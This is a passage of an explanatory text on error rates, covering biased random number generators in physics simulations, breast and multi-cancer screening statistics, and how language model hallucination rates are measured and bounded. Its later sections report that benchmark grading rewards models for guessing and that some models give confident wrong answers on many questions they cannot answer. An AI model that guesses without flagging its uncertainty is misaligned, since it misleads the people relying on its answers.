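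Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992), in *Monte Carlo simulations*, then tested the problem systematically. According to Murdoch (1993), in a statistics newsgroup summary titled *Re: Nonrandom Random Numbers?*, the physicists simulated a 16 × 16 grid with five generators, making 5 to 10 runs of ten million updates each. They compared the energy and the specific heat (which measures how much the energy fluctuates) with the exact values. With the Wolff algorithm, four of the five generators gave biased results. The biases were small, around one part in 10,000, but for each of these generators at least one of the two quantities was between 3 and 100 standard errors from the exact value. The fifth, the older generator, was within one standard error on both.

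Deng, Guo and colleagues (2008), in *Improving Random Number Generators in the Monte Carlo simulations*, repeated the test with R250, one of the faulty generators. Their result differed from the exact energy, whose size is 1.45306, by 0.00095. That error of 0.065% would not matter for most purposes, but it was 43 times the standard error, which was only 0.000022.

In *Cluster Monte Carlo*, Shchur and Blöte explain how R250 causes this. It makes each number by comparing the numbers 103 and 250 places back, bit by bit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose a walker takes another step whenever the first bit of the next number is 0 and stops when it is 1. Each walk begins just after the 1 that ended the previous walk. If the next 249 first bits are all 0, the generator makes the following one by comparing that old 1 with a 0. The result must be 1, so the walk always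 stops there, whereas a truly random bit would let it continue half the time. The Wolff algorithm uses a similar rule to stop growing a cluster, and the bias is worst when the average cluster contains about 250 atoms.

No generator in the original test was safe in every case. Coddington extended the test with more generators and 25 runs for each. The table shows how many standard errors the specific heat was from the exact value for three generators and three ways of updating the grid. CONG is the older generator from the original test, and DRAND48 is a standard one on Unix computers. Coddington treated any deviation above 3.3 standard errors as a failure.

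| Generator | Wolff | Swendsen–Wang | Metropolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R250 | 70.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| CONG | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| DRAND48 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Ferrenberg and colleagues concluded that researchers must test each algorithm together with the generator they intend to use, even if the generator has already passed other tests. Coddington objected that specialists had never considered some of these generators good, though R250 had done well in earlier statistical tests. James (1993), in *Good Generators Give Wrong Answers*, pointed out that no one had proved any generator random enough for any calculation, and that researchers had trusted generators mainly because they knew of no counterexamples. The experts who recommended the Baillie–PSW primality test relied on similar evidence.

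### Agreement between runs

Repeating a simulation may not reveal a faulty generator. In Coddington's tests of RAND, another standard Unix generator, the 25 runs sometimes agreed with one another more closely than would be expected by chance. This is probably because RAND starts repeating itself after a few billion numbers at most. Each run used up the whole cycle, so supposedly separate runs used similar sequences.

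A decade later, *Systematic errors due to linear congruential random-number generators with the Swendsen–Wang algorithm* (Ossola and Sokal, 2004) reported another failure, in simulations of the three-dimensional Ising model, which has no known exact solution. Ossola and Sokal used four versions of a generator that differed in one constant, checked that the four sets of results agreed within their error bars, and averaged them. On most grid sizes the results lay close to a smooth curve, as theory predicts. But the result for a grid with 128 atoms along each side was 3% below the curve, or 79 standard errors, and the result for 256 atoms was 21% above it, or 170 standard errors.

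The two physicists looked for a programming mistake, found none, and for several weeks had no idea what was wrong. They eventually realised that numbers in the generator's sequence were strongly correlated if the distance between them was a multiple of a large power of two. On the 128 and 256 grids, the program was using these correlated numbers in different parts of the same grid. Generators that worked with larger numbers removed the discrepancy. In a companion paper, *Dynamic critical behavior of the Swendsen–Wang Algorithm for the three-dimensional Ising model*, they report throwing away about nine and a half years of computing time.

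Ossola and Sokal's faulty generator belonged to the same family as DRAND48, which had passed all of Coddington's tests on a small two-dimensional grid. Coddington had also advised comparing results from at least two very different generators. The four versions they used were too similar for a comparison to reveal the problem.

The spread of repeated answers measures how consistent they are, whether they come from a simulation or from asking a language model the same question many times. An error that all the answers share does not change the spread. Ferrenberg found such an error by comparing his results with an exact answer, and Ossola and Sokal found theirs by also simulating grids that the fault did not affect.

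## Medical screening and error rates that depend on who is tested

Unlike a Monte Carlo run, a single screening result does not show how often such results are wrong. Researchers have to test many people, wait to see who has the disease, and count the mistakes.

They usually report the count as two percentages. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. Someone who tests positive instead wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. That is the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, how common the disease is among the people tested.

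### One test in two populations

Suppose a clinic tests 10,000 people for a disease that 0.5% of them have, and the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The test comes back positive for 45 of the 50 people who are ill and for 995 (10%) of the 9,950 who are healthy. Only 45 of the 1,040 positive results, or about 4%, are correct.

A specialist clinic then uses the same test on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease.

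| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 45 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 100 |
| False positives | 995 | 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.3% | 50% |

In general, with base rate $b$,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1-\text{specificity})(1-b)}$$

The manufacturer of such a test can't quote one predictive value that holds for every population, because the value depends on who is tested as well as on the test. Randomized primality tests have the same problem when primes are rare among the numbers tested. The overall share of correct results is not much help either. In the first clinic, the test is right 90% of the time, but a doctor who told everyone they were healthy without testing them would be right 99.5% of the time.

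Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, lists sensitivities for mammography (breast X-rays) from 55% to 91% and specificities from 84% to 97%. An error rate strictly applies only to its *reference population*, the set of cases on which researchers measured it. The same is true of a language model's score on a set of questions. Rabin's bound for primality tests holds for every composite number, so it doesn't have this restriction.

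### Testing the positives again

The first clinic can give the 1,040 people who tested positive a second test of the same quality. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second is positive for about 40.5 of the 45 ill people and 99.5 of the 995 healthy ones. About 29% of those who test positive twice are therefore ill, compared with 4% of those who test positive once.

The calculation is easier with odds. Ill people are nine times as likely as healthy people to test positive (90% against 10%), so each positive result multiplies the odds of illness by nine. The odds start at 1 to 199, rise to 9 to 199 after one positive result and reach 81 to 199 after two. A third positive result from an independent test would raise them to 729 to 199, a 79% probability of illness. But each extra test misses some of the remaining cases, so only 81% of ill people test positive twice.

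Real second tests may help much less, because whatever caused an error in the first test may cause the same error in the second. Suppose half of the 995 healthy people have a harmless trait that makes both tests positive. About 547 of the 995 then test positive again, and the predictive value after two tests is only 7%.

A second reader can also miss the same cancers as the first. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an AI program gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the breast cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of *interval cancers*, which come to light between one screening and the next. The program evidently had trouble with many of the same mammograms as the radiologists did. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked again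 at the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed, 19 had left no visible sign for a second reader to find, and the rest fell in between.

Doctors therefore try to follow up a positive result with a different kind of test, such as a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue.

### How often mammography is wrong

The invented test is fairly realistic. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports results for 458,175 American examinations with three-dimensional mammography. The base rate was 0.66%, the sensitivity 87.4% and the specificity 92.2%. For every 10,000 examinations, radiologists recalled about 834 women for further checks, of whom about 58 had cancer. They missed cancers in another 8 women that were found within a year.

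Only 6.9% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. After further imaging, doctors recommended a biopsy for about one in five recalled women, and 32.2% of those women had cancer. So follow-up in practice raised the predictive value about as much as the second test did in the example.

England recalls a smaller share of women than the United States. According to NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more* (2025), screening in 2023–24 led to further checks for 68,664 women and detected 16,677 cancers, so about one recall in four found cancer. The following year's figures, in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), imply that about 1.95 million women were screened in 2023–24, which makes the recall rate roughly 3.5%. Some of the difference in predictive value comes from the base rate. England invites women aged 50 to 70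 every three years, while many Americans start younger and go every year, so cancer is more likely to be present at each English examination.

Even a small risk adds up over many examinations. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, used nearly three million American examinations to estimate a woman's chance of at least one false alarm in ten years:

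| Screening | Three-dimensional | Ordinary digital |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 49.6% | 56.3% |
| Every two years | 35.7% | 38.1% |

A single yearly three-dimensional mammogram has a 6.8% chance of causing a false alarm. If each year's chance were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 50.6%, close to the estimate. But among women in their forties who are screened every year, the ten-year risk is 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones. Most false alarms end after some extra images. Only 1.1% of the three-dimensional examinations led to a biopsy recommendation for a woman without cancer.

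### Why health authorities accept these errors

A programme that gives half its regular participants a false alarm within ten years seems to need a strong justification. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), published by the World Health Organization, is the classic account of when screening is justified, and it proposes ten principles. The disease should be an important problem with a recognisable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The test should be suitable, and acceptable to the people who take it. The cost should be in proportion to medical spending as a whole, and screening should be a continuing process.

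Only two of the ten principles concern the test itself, and neither sets a maximum error rate. The others mostly concern what happens before and after the test, and two of them do the most to make errors tolerable.

Two things make screening errors tolerable: a reliable follow-up diagnosis and a treatment that works better when it starts early. If surgeons operated on every woman with a positive mammogram, more than nine in ten of those operations in the United States would be needless, and nobody would tolerate that. Because further tests come first, a false positive usually means some anxious days and another appointment. Without a treatment that works better early, even a correct positive result only gives the patient bad news sooner. A false negative leaves a woman roughly where she would have been without screening, unless it leads her to ignore a later symptom.

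A known error rate is only part of what makes screening acceptable. Authorities need it to work out how much harm errors will do, but that harm also depends on the follow-up and the treatment.

### The cut-off as a value judgment

A radiologist can be more or less suspicious of a mammogram, and someone has to decide how much suspicion justifies recalling the woman for more tests. A lower cut-off finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women. Better data can show how many cancers a given cut-off misses and how many healthy women it recalls, but choosing between cut-offs also requires a view on which error is worse.

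Suppose the probability that a woman has cancer is $p$. Recalling her does harm $F$ if she is healthy, and sending her home does harm $M$ if she is not. Recall does less harm on average when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Two people who agree on all the medical facts can still recall different women if they weigh the errors differently. Someone who considers a missed cancer 99 times as bad as a needless recall should recall every woman whose risk is above 1%, while someone who considers it 19 times as bad should recall only those whose risk is above 5%.

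Countries do seem to draw the line differently. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that Swedish radiologists working in the usual way had a specificity of 98.5%. That means 150 false alarms for every 10,000 women without cancer, compared with 780 in the American data. Swedish sensitivity was lower, at 73.8% against 87.4%, but part of that gap arises because the Swedish researchers counted as missed any cancer that appeared within two years of a clear mammogram, while the Americans stopped at one year.

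American experts have also set a range of acceptable recall rates, from 5% to 12%. The range has a lower limit because a radiologist who recalls very few women is probably missing cancers. Swedish radiologists would fall below that limit. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they recalled 2.0% of women in the first 80,033 examinations of the same trial. The range is a target, and many American radiologists also miss it. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures* (2026) reports that 71.5% of radiologists who use three-dimensional mammography fall within it.

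### The dispute over overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* is the discovery of a real disease that would never have caused harm. NHS England acknowledges that screening leads some women to be treated for slow-growing breast cancers of this kind. A biopsy does not correct the error, because the tissue is cancerous. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection in the usual statistics, so it raises both the sensitivity and the positive predictive value.

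Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, and since nearly all diagnosed patients are treated, nobody finds out what would have happened without treatment. Researchers can only compare groups of screened and unscreened women. Screened women have more cancer diagnoses, partly because screening finds some cancers years before they would have caused symptoms and partly because it finds some that never would have. Researchers disagree about how many of the cancers found would never have caused symptoms, and about how many deaths screening prevents.

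An independent British panel chaired by Michael Marmot concluded in 2012 that breast screening should continue. It estimated that screening prevents one death from breast cancer for about every three women it overdiagnoses. In a 2013 Cochrane review, Peter Gøtzsche and Karsten Jørgensen estimated that ten women are treated unnecessarily for each death avoided.

Both estimates relied mainly on the same randomised trials, most of which began decades ago. The panel put the reduction in breast cancer deaths from screening at 20%, while the Cochrane reviewers, who gave more weight to the trials they considered best randomised, assumed a 15% reduction and more overdiagnosis. Defenders of screening reply that high estimates of overdiagnosis often come from following women for too short a time, which makes cancers found early look like extra ones. Critics answer that treatment has improved since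 the trials, so finding a cancer early probably saves fewer lives now, while overdiagnosis does as much harm as before.

The critics make a good point about treatment, and old trials cannot resolve it. Even with an agreed ratio, people would have to decide whether saving one life justifies three needless cancer treatments. NHS England says that "most people feel the benefits of breast screening outweigh the possible risks".

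### A machine-learned reader on trial

The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether a machine-learned program could take over part of the radiologists' work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, the program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest with the program's help.

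In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published results on the main question, whether the new method would result in more interval cancers. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
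| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the new method no worse if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. They found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The method met that standard fairly narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

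Finding more cancers again raises the question of overdiagnosis. The European position paper treats the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, because doctors suspect overdiagnosis most often in cancers that have not invaded the surrounding tissue. But overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence of benefit.

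The researchers could evaluate Transpara without explaining how it arrives at a score. They compared it with radiologists, who also miss cancers, on the women it would actually serve, and every woman with a suspicious result still had the usual follow-up. This is the established way to judge a screening method, and it worked for a machine-learned tool too. The paper concludes that health services may now consider adopting AI-supported reading. However, MASAI's error rates strictly apply only to version 1.7 of the program, which the trial used. The study of different versions found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, with no improvement on interval cancers.

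### A blood test for many cancers

Galleri, made by the American company Grail, also uses machine learning, but opinion on it has been much more divided. It examines fragments of DNA in a blood sample for chemical marks typical of cancer and predicts where in the body the cancer started. *NHS-Galleri* (Swanton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 142,250 people in England aged 50 and over had either the test every year for three years or only the usual care. The table covers all the tests in the first group.

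| Result | Cancer diagnosed within a year | No cancer diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 937 | 864 |
| Negative | 2,114 | 193,231 |

The test missed more than two thirds of the cancers, since its sensitivity was only 30.7%. Yet 52.0% of its positive results were correct, a much higher share than for mammography, because its specificity was 99.55%. About 1.5% of the people tested had cancer, so the predictive value depended mostly on how rarely healthy people tested positive. With a specificity of 90% and the same sensitivity, only about 5% of positive results would have been correct. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?*, written for the public, states that if 200 people take the test, two will get a positive result and one of those two will have cancer.

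Galleri's error rates are therefore well known, but the trial failed on its main measure, a reduction in late-stage cancers (stages III and IV) among 12 types chosen in advance. The tested group had 706 of these cancers and the untested group had 688. It had 14% fewer stage IV cancers than the untested group (342 against 397) but more stage III cancers (364 against 291). An optimistic interpretation is that the test caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, which would matter to patients because survival is usually much better at stage III. But the confidence interval for the stage IV reduction only just excluded no effect, and the reduction was a secondary measure in a trial that had missed its primary one.

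The test may also cause some overdiagnosis. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers with the test and 3,400 without, and notes that nobody yet knows whether all the cancers found would have become serious or whether finding them early improves survival. In Wilson and Jungner's terms, the test lacks evidence that treatment after an earlier diagnosis helps. Mammography has a much lower predictive value but has trials that measured deaths, which suggests that authorities care more about what a positive result leads to than about how often it is right.

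On 23 September 2026 a panel of ten experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on Galleri. Mogensen reports in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle* that all ten agreed the test was safe. They voted six to four that it was effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. Colin Pritchard, a cancer researcher at the University of Washington, told Mogensen that the test might benefit people at high risk of cancer, but that false positives could lead to needless scans and biopsies for people at low risk. The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice. Vohnoutka reports in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that Grail was already selling the test in the United States without approval.

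## Error rates of language models and what can be guaranteed

Researchers measure a language model's error rate the way they measure a screening test's, by trying it on many cases with known answers. The result likewise depends on which cases they choose, and also on what they count as an error.

### Three ways to count the same errors

One prominent figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge made by the company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated program writes questions from authoritative sources on law, health, software engineering and other professional fields. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. The models cannot search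 the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another language model marks the answers.

The test's *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how readily a model guesses when it does not know. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are false. In autumn 2026, the rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

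Suppose a model with a rate of 59% gets 50 of 100 questions right, gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 50, which is 29.5, and declines the rest. Someone about to ask it a question has about a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer. Once the model has given an answer, the chance that it is wrong is about 37%, because 29.5 of its 79.5 answers are wrong.

The table gives these figures for four models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The number of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48, and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its net score of 67, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

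| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

Fable seems to guess at least as readily as Opus when it does not know the answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. A model's hallucination rate can rise because the model has learned something. If a model gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 40%, because it gave a wrong answer to 20 of the 50 questions it did not get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 67% (20 of 30), although it gives no more wrong answers than before.

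### Whether the figure applies to other questions

These rates measure errors on a set of hard questions that models had to answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports that the current set has 3,000 questions, each asked once. Most users ask for something else. They may want a well-known fact, which a model is more likely to get right, or a summary of a document they supply, which can go wrong in other ways.

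A change to the test in October 2026 showed how much the choice of questions matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models then scored lower, although they had not changed. Jackson and colleagues had already warned that their division of models into more and less reliable ones might not hold for easier or harder questions.

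Small changes to a question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. This drop probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary written questions, because the researchers built each group from a question that at least one of their trial models had failed, and 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved interpreting images.

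A model can also score misleadingly well on a test if it saw the questions during training. Artificial Analysis could check for this in AA-Omniscience because some of the questions are published and the rest are private. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones, so memorised questions do not seem to distort this test. Artificial Analysis still scores models only on the private questions.

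An error rate also applies to only one version of a model, as it did with Transpara, the program that reads mammograms. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 59%. These versions had different names, so a careful user could look up the new figure. But a company can also change a model without changing its name, and users then have no sign that the old error rate is out of date.

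The same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Many companies offer the same freely downloadable models over the internet, and some compress the model or limit the length of its answers to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 of these services with copies that the testers ran themselves. On tests of reasoning, tool use and long documents, 24 of the services scored significantly lower, far more than would be likely by chance.

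Users can avoid most of these problems by measuring the error rate on a random sample of their own questions. If they check 300 answers and find no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would answer 300 questions without a mistake only about 5% of the time. They need to repeat the check whenever the model or the kind of question changes.

### Searching for something rare

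Even a low error rate that applies to the user's task can mislead if the model is looking for something rare. Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, imagines a language model that reads each day's news reports and flags a certain kind of crisis. The crisis has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing each day, and the model is wrong 1% of the time, whether by missing a crisis or by reporting one that didn't happen.

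In 1,000 days, the model will on average flag about one real crisis and raise ten false alarms, so ten out of eleven alarms are false. Medical screening has the same base-rate problem. For half the alarms to be real, the model would have to raise a false alarm on only about one quiet day in 1,000.

Kucharski took the 1% from a leaderboard of models that summarise short documents and called it an optimistic assumption for this task. A person can check each alarm by reading the report behind it. However, Kucharski notes that someone tracking many kinds of rare event would soon have so many alarms to check that the model would save little work.

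### A lower bound on errors

An error rate measured on some questions does not limit the errors on others. A theorem might provide a broader guarantee, and Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem about *base models*, which have gone through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. They use it to argue that this training would lead to errors even if all the text were true.

Their proof uses the model as a classifier that must separate true statements in the training text from an equal number of random false ones. If there are $E$ possible false statements, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. Suppose the classifier accepts a share $a$ of the false statements and rejects a share $m$ of the true ones.

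1. The accepted false statements number $aE$, and each has a probability above $1/E$. The model therefore writes one of them with a probability of at least $a$.
2. The rejected statements make up a share $m$ of the training text. A base model's training pushes it to match the text, so it should also write rejected statements with a probability of about $m$.
3. Some rejected statements are true, but each has a probability of at most $1/E$. If false statements far outnumber true ones, the true ones add up to very little, so nearly all of $m$ comes from falsehoods.
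4. Altogether, the model writes a falsehood with a probability of at least about $a+m$, which is twice the judge's error rate.

With $V$ for the number of possible true statements and $\delta$ for any mismatch in the second step, the exact result is

$$\text{model's error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{judge's error rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

The judge will do badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless they were in the training text. A statistical method of Alan Turing's estimates how often such missing facts will come up. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays mentioned next will be missing from the sample. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will then answer at least about 20% of birthday questions wrongly, apart from $\delta$ and some smaller corrections. With 100 million training examples, those smaller corrections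 total about two percentage points.

This theorem gives a minimum error rate. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs a maximum, which Rabin's theorem gives for primality tests.

The theorem also implies little about finished chatbots, because later training can make $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinations entirely by using a database of answered questions and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

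### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli tried to prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must hallucinate. They used a diagonal argument, a standard method in the theory of computation. They numbered all possible language models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and numbered all possible questions in the same way. They then described a world in which the true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is wrong about at least one question in this world. A slightly more complex version of the argument makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

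The argument's definition of a hallucination is any response except the true answer, including "I don't know", so it does not conflict with the database example. The true answers are also invented to suit the list of models, so the argument cannot be used to predict which real questions a real model will get wrong, or how many.

Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that no model can avoid errors when there are infinitely many possible questions. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. The probabilities of all possible questions add up to one, so some finite list of questions must cover 99.9999% of what people will ask. A model that learned every answer on that list would be wrong at most once in a million questions, even if it were wrong about everything else.

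Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm would make hallucinations negligible, whatever the truth is and whichever questions people tend to ask. They leave open whether anyone could realistically prepare such data. For birthdays, the training text would have to contain nearly every birthday users will ask about, and no such text exists for most people. The result shows that inevitable hallucinations need not be frequent, but it does not give an error rate for any model available today.

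### Rewarding a model for declining

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist in finished models largely because of how researchers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but never lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

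They propose that tests should state a *confidence target* $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from guessing is positive exactly when $p$, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the target $t$. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. (The paper gives this penalty as two points, but its formula gives three.) The calculation resembles the one for a radiologist's cut-off, since both depend on how bad one mistake is compared with another. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%.

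The argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not prove that grading is the main cause. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and more than a year later OpenAI's newest model still guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The company may still train its models for tests that reward guessing, or it may think users prefer an answer. Google's much lower rates at least show that a capable model does not have to guess this often.

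AA-Omniscience also shows how poorly guessing used to work under stricter scoring. When the test came out in 2025, only 3 of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The best net score was 4.8. A year later, Fable scored 67 on a harder set of questions.

Declining to answer helps only if the model declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. If it declines half of them at random, it gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 40% of its answers are still wrong. If it declined exactly the 40 it would get wrong, it would give all 60 right answers and no wrong ones. Real models fall between these two cases.

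### Deleting doubtful claims

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can turn an unreliable measure of doubt into a promise about errors. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method does not make the model refuse a whole question. It deletes the parts of the answer that seem most doubtful:

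1. Collect $n$ questions like the ones that users will ask. Let the model answer them, split the answers into separate claims, and have people mark each claim as true or false.
2. Give every claim a score for how trustworthy it seems. One way is to ask the model the same question several more times and count how many of the new answers support the claim.
3. For each question, write down the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if all the claims were true.
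4. Sort these $n$ numbers from lowest to highest. To allow errors in a share $\alpha$ of answers, take the number in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
5. When a user asks a new question, delete every claim in the answer that does not score above the threshold.

Suppose there are nine test questions and the aim is for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. The highest score given to a false claim in each answer, from lowest to highest, is 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.85. The threshold is the eighth number, 0.60, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If a new answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.20, the method keeps the three above 0.60 and deletes the other two.

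The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine test questions, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with theirs. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the method deletes every false claim. The remaining text is therefore entirely true at least 80% of the time.

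This is a *coverage guarantee*, and it holds even if the trust scores are poor. With poor scores, some false claims get high trust scores, which raises the threshold and makes the method delete more true claims. In the extreme case it deletes everything, and an empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. A coverage figure therefore means little unless developers also report how much text remains.

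Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems. They reached 80–90% coverage and kept most of the original text. In mathematics, however, a later step may make no sense if an earlier one is removed. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore recorded which steps depended on which, and kept a step only if the steps supporting it were also kept. They reached 90% on mathematics problems under this stricter standard and still kept at least 80% of the claims.

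A coverage of 90% still allows a false claim in one answer out of ten, and a much stronger guarantee would require many more hand-checked questions. The position in step 4 must not be greater than $n$, or there is no threshold to choose and the method has to delete everything. An error rate of one in a million would therefore require at least 999,999 questions with hand-checked answers. Ten rounds of the Miller–Rabin test give a bound that low for any composite number, without any hand-checked examples.

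The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible sets of test questions, and an unlucky set produces a threshold that is too low. For a target of 90%, the true coverage typically differs from the target by about four percentage points with 50 test questions and about one point with 1,000.

More seriously, the promise is an average over users' questions. Suppose three quarters of the questions are about famous people and one quarter about obscure ones. If the method leaves no false claims in 95% of the answers about famous people but in only 35% of those about obscure people, overall coverage is exactly 80%. The developers have kept their promise, but someone who asks only about obscure people will find false claims in most answers. If users ask about obscure people more often than the test set did, overall coverage will also fall below the promised 80%.

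Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, adjust the threshold to the kind of question. Their method can also give a weaker guarantee on a difficult topic if a strong one would require removing too much of the answer. This helps with groups of questions that developers can identify in advance. But statisticians have shown that, without further assumptions, no conformal method can give a useful guarantee for each individual question.

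## Calibrated probabilities, from rain forecasts to a model's stated confidence

A coverage guarantee applies to a batch of answers as a whole. A weather forecaster gives each day its own probability, so people can treat a day with a 10% chance of rain differently from one with a 90% chance. This helps them only if the percentages match how often it actually rains.

### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

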